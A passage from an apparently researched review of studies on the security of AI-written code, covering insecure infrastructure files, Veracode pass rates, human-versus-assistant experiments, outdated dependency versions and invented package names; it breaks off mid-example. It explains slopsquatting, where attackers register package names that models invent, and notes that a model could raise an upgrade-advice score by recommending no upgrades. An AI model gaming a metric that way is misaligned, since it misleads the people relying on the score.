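*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on infrastructure-as-code files, with scenarios based on insecure scripts from GitHub. Even when the prompt explicitly asked for secure code, 44% of ChatGPT's outputs and 34% of Gemini's had a security smell (a pattern that suggests a security problem) and no warning. The scenarios, like those of Pearce and colleagues, leaned towards insecure solutions, so ordinary requests would probably give lower rates.

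The same study tested the models' advice on existing scripts. Most of it was general security recommendations (83% for ChatGPT and 93% for Gemini), and the rest included explicit corrections to the code (15% and 5%). General advice may be correct but still leave the setting unchanged, especially if the person asking doesn't know which line to change.

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found configuration smells, which can include problems other than security, in more than 35% of the Kubernetes manifests ChatGPT wrote. *GenSIaC* (2025) cites Saavedra and João's finding that 10.4% to 40.1% of human-written infrastructure scripts had at least one security weakness, depending on the project. The rates for AI-written files are near the top of that range, but the studies used different scripts and scanners, so they can't show whether models do worse than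 people.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also lists unencrypted storage and excessive permissions among the typical problems. It adds that scanners can miss combinations of permissions that let an attacker gain more access. For example, permission to start a server and permission to assign roles to servers may each be harmless alone, but someone with both can start a server with an administrator's role and use it to control the whole account.

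It is unclear how much damage such files do. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) cites a figure of 68% for cloud security incidents that come from misconfigured infrastructure code. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) cites nearly 23% for incorrectly configured cloud resources, which ought to be the broader category. At least one figure must be wrong, or the two must define an incident very differently. The Terraform study also notes that earlier tests of AI-written infrastructure files mostly checked whether the files were valid and did their job, so there is much less security evidence for configuration than for application code.

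### Counting flaws when one application has many

A tester can score a short program as either vulnerable or not, but this works badly for whole applications. Theori found resource-exhaustion flaws in nearly every project, so the share of vulnerable applications would have been close to 100% for every model and could not have been used to tell which model was better.

Counting the flaws helps, but the result depends on what one divides by. Suppose two assistants each build the same ten applications:

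| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with at least one flaw | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Flaws in total | 40 | 60 |
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 46,000 |
| Flaws per application | 4 | 6 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The assistants have the same share of flawed applications, but A has fewer flaws per application and B has fewer per line. B has fewer per line only because it wrote 2.3 times as much code for the same job. That ratio is realistic, as Kadam cites a study in which agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Extra harmless lines don't protect an application from attack, so flaws per application is the better measure when both assistants build the same thing. Flaws per line is more useful for comparing programs of very different sizes, but even then the tester should report the amount of code.

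For access control, the number of flaws per opportunity is an even better measure. If 3 of the 300 endpoints that need a permission check lack one, the rate is 1%, which can be compared with the rate for an application with 20 such endpoints. The tester has to list these endpoints, which takes work but also shows where to look for flaws.

The tester also needs a rule for what counts as one flaw, since 40 endpoints with no rate limit could be one flaw or 40. A workable rule is to count one flaw per fix. A single setting can limit all 40 endpoints, so they count as one flaw, while five endpoints that each need their own permission check count as five. A default secret key also counts as one flaw, even though it can compromise every account, so serious flaws need a separate count.

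Tests such as SusVibes avoid most of these problems because each task has one known flaw, and a solution either has it or doesn't. Their rates are easy to compare, but they leave out anything else that might be wrong with the code. SecureVibeBench covers part of this gap with a scanner. Of all solutions, 4.9% were correct and free of the original flaw but had new problems flagged by the scanner. The researchers compared the code before and after each change, so they didn't count flaws already in the project against the agent.

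The natural unit for counting findings in infrastructure files is the resource, such as one server or one storage area, but a count per resource is hard to interpret by itself. *Compared to What?* gives the example of a model whose files average eight findings per resource. The model may write insecure files, or the scanner may flag almost any file that heavily. To tell which, a tester has to run human-written files through the same scanner.

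## Comparing model generations and human programmers

A study that compares an old model with a new one, or a model with people, needs the same tasks and the same judge for both. Otherwise a difference in the test can look like a difference between the models or the people.

Comparing model generations also requires testing more than one model from each period. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5, and the security company Veracode tested them all on the same 80 coding tasks. According to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), GPT-5 Mini had a security pass rate of 72%, GPT-5 had 70%, GPT-5 Nano 65% and GPT-5-chat 52%. GPT-4.1, from April of that year, had 59%, so a comparison with a single GPT-5 version could have shown anything from a 13-point improvement to a 7-point decline.

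A tester can guard against this by testing several models from each period, comparing small models with small ones, and rerunning at least one old model every time. If the old model's score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. It also helps to save every answer, because companies withdraw old models and the tester can run the saved answers through new versions of the scanner.

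### Veracode's series from 2025 to October 2026

Veracode has run a series of this kind since 2025. Each of its 80 tasks is a single function in which a comment replaces part of the code, and the model writes the missing part. In one example, the comment asks for the row in a table of users that matches a given ID, which a model can fetch by joining the ID into the query text or by using a parameterised query. The prompts don't mention security. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination. The weaknesses are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, outdated cryptography and log injection, in which a program writes a user's text to its log without neutralising line breaks, so an attacker can forge entries.

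Veracode's own scanner then checks each function for the one weakness its task could lead to. Veracode picked weaknesses on which it considers the scanner very accurate, and it didn't review the results by hand. It also ran no functional tests, but it read a small sample of the code and says it was extremely rare for a program to be safe only because it didn't do its task.

The pass rates below come from that first report, from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and from the October release, in which Veracode (2026) announced the first clear improvement in the series.

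| Security pass rate | 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Outdated cryptography | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Python | 62% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| C# | 55% | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| JavaScript | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
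| Java | 29% | 29% | 30% | 31% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol led the October edition with 73%, at most one task out of 80 more than the 72% GPT-5 Mini had reached a year earlier. Veracode presents the result as a clear improvement on a previous high of 68%, but its *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), a summary of the summer results, also gives 72% as the previous year's best.

Veracode's average covers the newest models each time, 11 in the summer and 18 in October, so it depends on which models Veracode includes. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max was included and scored 50% both times, which is weak evidence that the tasks and scanner had not changed. Results for individual companies' newer models are more informative than the average.

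| Company | Models tested in 2025 | Models tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 59%, GPT-5 70% | GPT-5.5 68%, GPT-5.6 Sol 70%, GPT-6-Sol 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 53%, Sonnet 4.5 50% | Sonnet 5 66%, Sonnet 5.5 72% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 51% | Gemini 3.7 Flash 60%, 3.8 Flash 62% |
| xAI | Grok 4 55% | Grok 4.6 58%, Grok 4.7 69% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Coder 480B 50% | Qwen 3.7-Max 50%, 3.8-Max 68% |

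OpenAI's large improvement came with GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-6-Sol scores only 3 points higher. Veracode found the intervening GPT-5.1 and 5.2 no better than GPT-4.1. Anthropic's models stayed close to 50% from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, and Veracode still described their scores as flat in spring 2026, when it tested Claude 4.6. The next generation scored 16 to 22 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. A rough 95% interval for a score of 73% on 80 tasks is 62% to 81%, so the order of the top ten means little, but a 22-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

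### Which weaknesses account for the gain

Veracode attributes the October gain mainly to cross-site scripting, where the pass rate rose from 15% to 18%. That rise can explain only part of the gain, because cross-site scripting makes up a quarter of the tasks and so adds less than one point to the overall rate. Together, the changes in all four weaknesses since the summer add a little over one point, but the average rose by six.

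The October figures for the four weaknesses average 50.5%, while the 18 models on the October list average 62%. Every weakness has the same number of tasks, so Veracode must have calculated the figures by weakness over a different set of models, most likely a larger one that includes old models. The same is probably true of the figures by language, which average 53%.

The overall scores show roughly where the best models improved. A model that passes every SQL injection and cryptography task and fails all the others scores 50%, close to what many models scored in 2025. A model that scores 73% has passed about 58 of the 80 tasks. Even if it passed all 40 of the easier SQL injection and cryptography tasks, it must also have passed at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, or 45%. The published average pass rates for these two weaknesses are 18% and 13%. So the leading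 models have improved on flaws that earlier models nearly always left in, and by more than Veracode's breakdown suggests.

Veracode's explanation of why some flaws persist is less convincing. In the spring it attributed failures on both cross-site scripting and log injection to data flow. In October it attributed the log injection failures to the need to follow data through several functions, but called cross-site scripting the easiest flaw to fix through pattern recognition. In this test, however, the model sees only one function, and the 2025 report acknowledges that a model can't tell from one function which variables hold untrusted text. To pass, it has to clean every variable. That is a sensible precaution, but a programmer who could see the whole program might reasonably skip it where the text is known to be safe, so the very low pass rates for these two weaknesses partly reflect the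 format of the tasks.

Veracode sells code scanning, and its October release promotes that product. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder, says that a mid-tier model with a 60% pass rate plus Veracode scanning is more accurate than a frontier model with a 73% pass rate and no verification, but the release includes no measurement of that combination. Veracode also uses its own scanner to decide whether code passes, so code corrected until the scanner reports no flaws would pass by definition.

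The summary of the summer results also applies the 44% failure rate to half of a codebase, on the grounds that AI now writes about half of all committed code. But a security flaw is easy to introduce in every one of the 80 tasks, so the rate doesn't apply to code in general.

### The 2021 Copilot scenarios, two years later

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of Pearce and colleagues' test on a newer version of Copilot. They used 29 scenarios covering 12 weaknesses and collected up to 55 suggestions per scenario. Of the 411 valid programs, 112 (27.3%) were vulnerable. They reported a 2021 rate of 36.5% for the same scenarios, slightly below the 38.4% in the original paper. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable in 5 of the 29 scenarios, compared with 11 in 2021.

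The improvement was uneven:

| Weakness | Vulnerable in 2021 | Vulnerable in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected passwords | 40 of 61 | 3 of 46 |
| Passwords and keys written into the code | 13 of 66 | 0 of 47 |
| Uploads of dangerous files | 32 of 63 | 12 of 36 |
| SQL injection | 33 of 57 | 23 of 52 |
| Missing identity check before a critical step | 16 of 55 | 21 of 44 |
| Unsafe loading of data from strangers | 20 of 68 | 35 of 57 |

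GitHub had announced a filter in February 2023 meant to block suggestions containing passwords, SQL injection or path traversal (letting a user reach files outside the permitted folder). In the test, passwords in the code disappeared. SQL injection disappeared from one of its three scenarios but became more common in another, rising from 12 of 25 programs to 19 of 27. Because the filter is part of Copilot and not the model inside it, the test can't show how much the model itself had improved. De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, raise the same objection to a study by Elgedawy and colleagues. That study followed nine AI platforms through three versions between 2023 and 2025 and found no consistent fall in the number of vulnerabilities.

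Majdinasab and colleagues also used a newer version of CodeQL, which didn't work with the special rules Pearce and colleagues had written for passwords in the code and for one path-traversal scenario. Without those scenarios, the share of vulnerable suggestions falls from 37.9% in the older study to 31.3% in the newer one, an improvement of under 7 points instead of 9. In one of the password scenarios, most of the new suggestions contained errors, and the reviewers marked them as not vulnerable. Majdinasab and colleagues also removed duplicates more strictly, treating programs that differed only in names and comments as the same. Pearce and colleagues archived their suggestions, so running the old programs through the new CodeQL could separate some of these effects.

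### Whether security is falling behind

Many researchers conclude from such figures that security lags far behind function. Models now write code that compiles nearly every time, but about four in ten answers to Veracode's tasks are still insecure. Veracode named its summer announcement *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). De Moura and colleagues summarise a study that Cannavale and colleagues described in almost the same words. It covered four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama and measured the functionality-security gap, the share of a model's programs that work minus the share that both work and resist attack. The gap narrowed over time for GPT and Claude but not for Llama.

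De Moura and colleagues measured the same gap on a larger scale. They tested 32 models from seven companies, covering three successive generations from each. The models wrote functions in five languages for 119 tasks, which covered 31 weaknesses and came with functional tests and attacks. Each model answered every task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but no family closed the gap. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap as wide as the one Cannavale and colleagues had found for Llama. As a group, models with published weights, which anyone can run, did not lag behind the others.

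Models can make real progress even when the gap stays constant, though. For example, an old model's programs might work 50% of the time and both work and resist attack 30% of the time, while a new model's figures are 90% and 70%. The gap is 20 points for both models, but the share of working programs that are vulnerable falls from 40% to 22%.

The results also depend on the number of attempts. De Moura and colleagues scored the models with one attempt per task and again with 50, where one good answer is enough. A model that writes a secure, working program one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one in 50 tries. The 50-attempt score therefore shows whether a model can write the safe version, while the single-attempt score is closer to what a programmer gets. Every family narrowed its gap significantly on at least one score, but Google's did so only with 50 attempts.

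Other studies of recent models point towards slow progress. Kadam found that security rose with general capability across thirteen current models. On the SusVibes tasks, the highest share of solutions that were both correct and secure rose from about 13% for the models of 2025 to 37% for Claude Fable 5.1, although the scoring changed in between. By contrast, an older study, *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, reports that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more often than its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo, and Llama 3 models more often than the CodeLlama models built on Llama 2. That study covered only eight models, and CodeLlama was specialised for code, so the Llama models differed in more than generation.

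Frontier models still make some well-documented mistakes, although some people read the evidence as showing that they now fail only on harder ones. Veracode's 84% on SQL injection and Theori's finding that injection was rare in whole applications support that reading. But de Moura and colleagues found that most models still leave in log injection, which has had a CWE entry for years and which a programmer can prevent in a line or two. The same is true of HTTP response splitting, where line breaks in a user's text let an attacker write part of the server's reply. De Moura and colleagues also found that the newest OpenAI and Google models had become worse on some memory and integer mistakes that C programmers have known about for decades.

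Whether the safe version is also the ordinary way to do the job may be a better predictor than how well known the flaw is. Database libraries offer parameterised queries as a standard feature, and Veracode points out that these are safe wherever the input comes from. By contrast, removing line breaks from a log entry is an extra step, and functional tests pass without it. De Moura and colleagues similarly observe that models take the approach that the prompt or library offers.

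Their results also give reason not to assume that an upgrade is safe. Compact models were usually less secure than the flagship of the same generation, though the gap narrowed over time and Gemini 3.7 Flash matched its larger counterpart. Most models produced vulnerable code most often in C, and the risk from the same weakness varied widely between languages. A team that writes C and switches models should therefore rerun its own security tests and compare the results for each weakness, because a better average can hide a weakness that has returned.

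### Copilot on mistakes that people had made

None of these studies shows whether people do better. Asare and colleagues examined this question using C and C++ projects in which a developer had introduced a vulnerability and somebody had later fixed it. They restored the code to the point just before the mistake and let Copilot continue it. According to Majdinasab and colleagues' summary, Copilot wrote the original vulnerable code in 33% of cases and the fixed code in 25%. In the other 42%, its code resembled neither.

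Among the answers that matched one of the two versions, 57% matched the vulnerable one. According to Kadam, Copilot repeated the mistake more often than the fix, but less consistently than a human developer would. However, the study includes only cases in which a person made the mistake, so the human failure rate is necessarily 100%, and any assistant that avoids a single flaw does better. The human code in SusVibes fails every security test for the same reason.

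Another problem is that the 42% of generations that resemble neither version could be safe or could contain another flaw, and comparing them with the two known versions doesn't show which. Copilot's overall vulnerability rate would be about 54% if half of them were vulnerable, and about 37% if a tenth were. An exploit test like the ones in SecureVibeBench would show whether the original flaw came back, but it would miss new ones.

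A fair comparison needs people who do the same tasks without an assistant, and the tasks can't have been chosen because someone had failed at them. Two groups of researchers ran experiments like this when assistants were new.

### People with and without an assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people a series of short, security-related programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Of these, 33 people could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one. The tasks included encrypting and decrypting a text, signing a message, restricting a program to one folder and adding a record to an SQL database.

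Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code overall than those without it, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure. In the SQL task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant (36%) wrote code open to injection, compared with 1 of the 14 without it (7%). The groups were small, so the 29-point difference is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from 8 to 50 points. The results for the C task were mixed. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

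Sandoval and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion in *Lost at C*, published at about the same time. They asked 58 computer science students to write a shopping list program in C using a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. Some of the students had an assistant based on Codex. These students produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others, and the researchers concluded that the assistant did not introduce new security risks in this setting.

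The two results are compatible, mainly because the tasks were so different. In Perry and colleagues' tasks, a person can easily accept a short suggestion that is unsafe but works when they try it. Managing memory in C is hard for students, so even the group without an assistant makes plenty of mistakes, which leaves the assistant less room to add to them. A bad memory address also often crashes the program, so students in both groups find some of their mistakes themselves. The mixed results for Perry and colleagues' own C task fit this explanation.

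The two studies also measured different things. Perry and colleagues judged whether each person's answer to a task was secure. Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs in a larger program and tested whether the bug rate with the assistant exceeded the rate without it by more than a set margin. Neither experiment was large. With groups of 33 and 14, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a single task only if the difference is about 40 percentage points or more. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed, and the size of any effect they did detect is uncertain.

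Both experiments used models from 2022, so their numbers don't apply to current assistants. The way people work with assistants has changed even more. Participants in 2022 saw one suggestion at a time and decided whether to keep it, whereas someone using a coding agent receives a finished change, perhaps hundreds of lines long, and decides how carefully to read it. Overconfidence could do more damage with an agent, because the person has less reason to look at any particular line. But the agent may also be better than the person at avoiding textbook injection flaws. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

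A new trial would have to separate the agent's skill from the value of the person's review. It could do this by giving the same tasks to people working alone, an agent working alone, and people who can use the agent and edit its work. If the agent alone writes vulnerable code on 40% of the tasks and people with the agent deliver it on 38%, their review has caught very few of the vulnerabilities. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between vulnerability rates of 30% and 40%, the trial needs about 350 finished tasks in each group, and more if each person does several, because one person's answers resemble each other.

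### Flaws traced to AI tools in real projects

Real projects provide far more data than experiments, but assistants aren't assigned to them at random. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers compared the change in these projects after adoption with the change over the same period in projects that didn't adopt Cursor (a difference-in-differences design). Development sped up a lot, but only temporarily, while scanner warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher.

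This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because it removes trends that affect all projects. But most scanner warnings have nothing to do with security, and a project that grows faster will collect more warnings even if each line is as good as before. Teams may also adopt an agent just before writing a lot of new code in a hurry.

Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they count only what each AI-written commit added. They also found, according to Kadam, that a substantial share of the problems these commits introduced remained in the latest version of the projects. The study has no matching set of human commits, so it can't show whether human mistakes are fixed sooner.

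Even a carefully checked count of insecure code in real projects can change a lot with the sample. An early version of Fu and colleagues' study of Copilot code on GitHub gave a rate of about 36%, which Majdinasab and colleagues cite, but the later version gives 27%.

Public vulnerability records are a more direct source, because each describes a flaw that somebody found and reported. To trace one to an AI tool, a researcher finds the change that fixed the flaw, goes back through the project's history to the change that introduced it, and looks there for a sign of an assistant, such as a co-author line. Each step misses some cases. Suggestions accepted line by line and code pasted from a chat usually leave no mark, and some programmers turn off the co-author line. Some flaws come from two changes that are harmless separately, so no single change introduced them.

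This kind of count can mislead in both directions. Suppose a set of projects has 1,000 new vulnerabilities, 300 of them in code written by assistants. If researchers can trace 80% of the vulnerabilities to a single change, and a quarter of the AI-written changes are marked as such, they will find 60 of the 300. Reporting that AI caused 6% of the vulnerabilities would understate its true share by a factor of five. But even finding all 300 would not show that AI-written code is worse than human code. If assistants wrote 30% of all the code in these projects, AI-written and human code would be equally flawed, and if they wrote 50%, the AI-written code would have fewer vulnerabilities per line.

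The share of AI-written code also has to come from the period when the flawed code was written. A flaw can sit in a project for years before anyone reports it, so most of today's records concern code that people wrote before coding agents existed. The number of records traced to AI tools will keep rising for some time even if the tools stay the same or improve, because more of the code that reporters examine will have come from them. Comparing flaws per 1,000 changes between AI-marked and other changes from the same projects and months would remove this effect. The two groups would still differ in the kind of work, since programmers use assistants mostly for code that matters less for security.

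## Checking dependency versions against the knowledge cutoff

Flaws in the packages a program installs are easier to check than flaws in its own code. Public databases list the known vulnerabilities in each release of a package and the date each vulnerability was disclosed. A tester can compare those dates with the model's knowledge cutoff.

### Why models name old versions

An assistant that writes Python can state a version beside the import or in a separate list that the installer reads:

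```
# In the code, as a comment beside the import
import requests  # version==2.31.0

# In the file requirements.txt
requests==2.31.0
```

If the dependency list specifies version 2.31.0 of requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, everyone who installs the program gets that release, which dates from May 2023. If the list gives no version number, the installer normally fetches the newest release.

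In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and note a version beside each import. When the models gave a version for the requests library, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases, although the library has more than 50 releases. For numpy, it was 1.24.3 in 43% of cases.

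The cutoff limits how new a suggested version can be, but the median version each model named was 9 to 31 months older than its cutoff, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues think this is because an older release has had years to appear in documentation and other people's dependency lists. If 100 new public files a month mentioned each popular release, a release that was 30 months old at the cutoff would appear in 3,000 files and a two-month-old one in 200. A model that repeats the most common text would name the older release, even though its training data contains both.

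Two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models fit this explanation. The cutoff is December 2024 for Qwen3 and January 2026 for Qwen3.5, but the median release date of the versions in their code moved only from March or May 2023 (depending on the size of the Qwen3 model) to June 2023. The cutoffs are uncertain because the researchers got them by asking the models, as they did for six of the ten models. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so a January cutoff is hard to believe. If the real cutoff was six months earlier, the lag would still be about two years.

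The age of the questions may add to the lag, because three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022 and a model may answer an old question with the versions of that time.

### How often the suggested versions are vulnerable

When the models noted versions beside their imports, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks involved at least one package version with a known vulnerability. These rates are high partly because the researchers used only questions about libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and counted a version as vulnerable whether or not the program used the affected function.

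Some of the vulnerable versions also did not come from the models. The most common, Django 6.0.1, appears 400 times across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, but Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 never named a version released after its August 2025 cutoff. The study must have counted imports without a version as the newest release available in February 2026, when the researchers froze their data.

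In a second test, the models had to write a `requirements.txt` file. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of the packages, so the study assumed the newest release for nearly all of them. Even so, 28.1% of its tasks had a known vulnerability, compared with 46.2% when it noted versions beside the imports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar gaps. Naming versions from memory therefore added roughly 17 to 20 percentage points for these three models, and the rest of their vulnerability rate would probably have remained if they had named no versions.

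Rates in real projects are much lower. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed changes to a project). They counted a version as vulnerable only if its flaw was public when the pull request was submitted. Coding agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and people in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A safe version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

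The agents' pull requests fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while the human ones fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. This doesn't show that people choose better on the same task. The human pull requests changed almost ten dependencies each on average, compared with fewer than two for the agents, so many of the human ones may have been bulk updates meant to fix old flaws.

The 2.46% is a share of packages and the 36.7% to 55.7% is a share of tasks, but that explains only a little of the difference. Many packages in real projects have no recorded vulnerabilities, and an agent can let the package manager choose the version instead of recalling one.

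Vendors have published higher figures. Endor Labs found in 2025 that four in five dependency versions recommended by coding assistants were unsafe, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*. That figure combines vulnerable versions with invented ones, which are a different problem.

Sonatype, which sells a tool for choosing dependency versions, measured invented versions separately. In its *From Guesswork to Grounded*, GPT-5 recommended upgrades for 36,870 package versions that companies were using, and 27.76% of the recommended versions did not exist. For the best of seven models in Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, the rate was about 6%. But the newest models also advised keeping the current version about a third of the time, up from a sixth. This advice left a known vulnerability in place in 5% to 7%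 of cases and was harmless in the rest. A test of upgrade advice should count the cases that left a vulnerability as failures, or a model can improve its score by recommending no upgrades.

A version that doesn't exist is usually a nuisance rather than a security problem, because the installation fails. Only a package's owner can publish new versions of it, unless somebody takes over the owner's account. Attackers did this to color, a JavaScript package, in September 2025 and published a malicious version 5.0.1. Sonatype found that GPT-5 had recommended that version. GPT-5 came out a month before the attack, so it must have guessed the next number.

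### Deprecated functions

The same habit affects functions within a package. A deprecated function is one that the maintainers still include but advise against using, often because they plan to remove it. In an example from *APILOT* (2024), Copilot used the constant `PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2`, which ties a program's encrypted connections to one version of the TLS protocol. Python's maintainers deprecated it in 2016, years before the cutoff of any Copilot model. *APILOT* also lists `read_pickle`, a function in the data library pandas that can run code hidden in the file it opens. Pandas still supports that function, so a newer cutoff would not help.

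*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) reports that every model it tested used deprecated functions when completing code, and that the surrounding code influenced this. An assistant that continues an old file will tend to keep the old style.

Wang and colleagues give a rough rate for newer models. In the `requirements.txt` test, programs written by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran mostly against the newest packages. In 5.6% to 7.0% of tasks, the first error a type checker reported was a function or other attribute missing from the installed package. Some were probably invented functions or false alarms, and the figure omits deprecated functions that still exist.

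To find calls to deprecated functions, a tester can run the Python code with `-W error::DeprecationWarning`, which turns most deprecation warnings into errors. The tester can then check why the maintainers deprecated each function, since many deprecations are unrelated to security.

### Packages that don't exist

Assistants sometimes tell programmers to install packages that have never existed. A knowledge cutoff would instead cause the model to leave out packages released after that date.

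In the largest study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. They used about 40,000 programming questions, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same questions to five newer models. Its November 2026 version, which corrects the earlier ones, reports that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. The best commercial model in the older study had a rate of 3.59%, so two years of newer training data made almost no difference to the best rate. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did as well as the others. Smaller models that run on a user's own computer can do much worse. *Names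 Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) measured rates of 0% to 10% on routine requests and 40% to 73% on requests designed to provoke an invented name.

These mistakes are easy to overcount. The Python module `cv2` comes in a package called `opencv-python`, so `import cv2` is correct even if no package has that name. Churilov's earlier versions counted such cases as inventions and relied on outdated package lists. His rates fell by about a fifth when he corrected both errors and checked the names against the live registries, the public sites from which installers download packages. He also compared each package's date with the date of the answer, because a package registered after the answer was still an invention when the model named it.

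Invented package names are a security risk because anyone with an email address can register them on PyPI, the Python registry, or npm, the JavaScript registry, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker can put many questions to a model, collect the names it invents and publish malicious packages under them. Anyone who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces the term for this attack, slopsquatting, to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

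All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of them. Such attacks seem rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers who wanted to stop attackers from using the names. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

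An existence check catches an invented package name only until someone registers it. Raj and Sahu therefore follow their existence check with a classifier that uses the package's name and registry data.

### Dating each vulnerability

To isolate the effect of the cutoff, a tester needs three dates for each vulnerable version a model suggests: when the vulnerability became public, when the maintainers first released a fixed version, and the model's cutoff.

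Two vulnerabilities in requests 2.31.0 show how this works. Both are in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of individual vulnerabilities. CVE-2024-35195 became public in May 2024 and can make the library stop checking a website's identity on later connections. CVE-2024-47081 became public in June 2025 and can leak stored login details to the wrong site.

| Model | Cutoff | Flaw from May 2024 | Flaw from June 2025 |
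|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2024, according to the model | After the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | Before the cutoff | Before the cutoff |

So on these dates, the cutoff could explain why Kimi suggested 2.31.0, but not why GPT-5.4 did. However, the release that fixed the second flaw came out only two months before GPT-5.4's cutoff, so very little of the model's training data can have mentioned that release. It helps to repeat the split with the cutoff set six months earlier. If the result changes a lot, many cases are close to the cutoff.

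Wang and colleagues dated all 1,410 vulnerabilities in their results and paired each model with each vulnerability in the versions counted for it. In 81.8% of the pairs, the vulnerability was public before the model's knowledge cutoff. The share ranged from 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91% for Qwen3.5. By this measure, the cutoff explains at most about 18% of the pairs.

That figure is only approximate. It counts each vulnerability once per model, however many answers it appeared in. It also depends on how much time passed between a model's cutoff and February 2026, when the researchers' data ended. Qwen3.5's reported cutoff left only about a month for new disclosures, so its share was bound to be high. The Django 6.0.1 cases, in which the models hadn't chosen the release, probably lower the figure because vulnerabilities in such a new release mostly became public after the models' cutoffs.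 The researchers didn't date the fixes, so some of the vulnerabilities in the 81.8% may have had no safe version before the cutoff.

### Repeating the test with a lookup

The next step is to rerun the same tasks with current version information in the prompt. Wang and colleagues supplied a list of package versions, choosing a release without known vulnerabilities wherever one existed. The share of tasks with a vulnerable version fell from 36.7–55.7% to 10.9–27.6%. Some of the remaining cases involved libraries with no safe release, and in others the model added packages that were not on the list. Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions, without giving them the list, lowered the rate by at most 2.2 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by 4.3 points.

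Sonatype let GPT-5 Nano, a small model, use its product to look up package versions. On 397 difficult packages, the share of recommendations that named a nonexistent version fell from 88.9% to 6.8%. Without the tool, 32.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations for the same packages named nonexistent versions. Sonatype chose about 220 of the packages because GPT-5 Nano had previously named nonexistent versions for them, so the comparison favors the product. The tool also returns ranked recommendations, which leaves the model little to decide. Sonatype gives inconsistent totals for the vulnerabilities that remain after an upgrade (about 4,100 serious ones in one passage and more than 10,800 in another).

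A large improvement with a lookup doesn't prove that the cutoff was to blame. Suppose an assistant names 500 package versions, 150 of them vulnerable, and a tester repeats the run with a live registry and a vulnerability database. The numbers here are invented:

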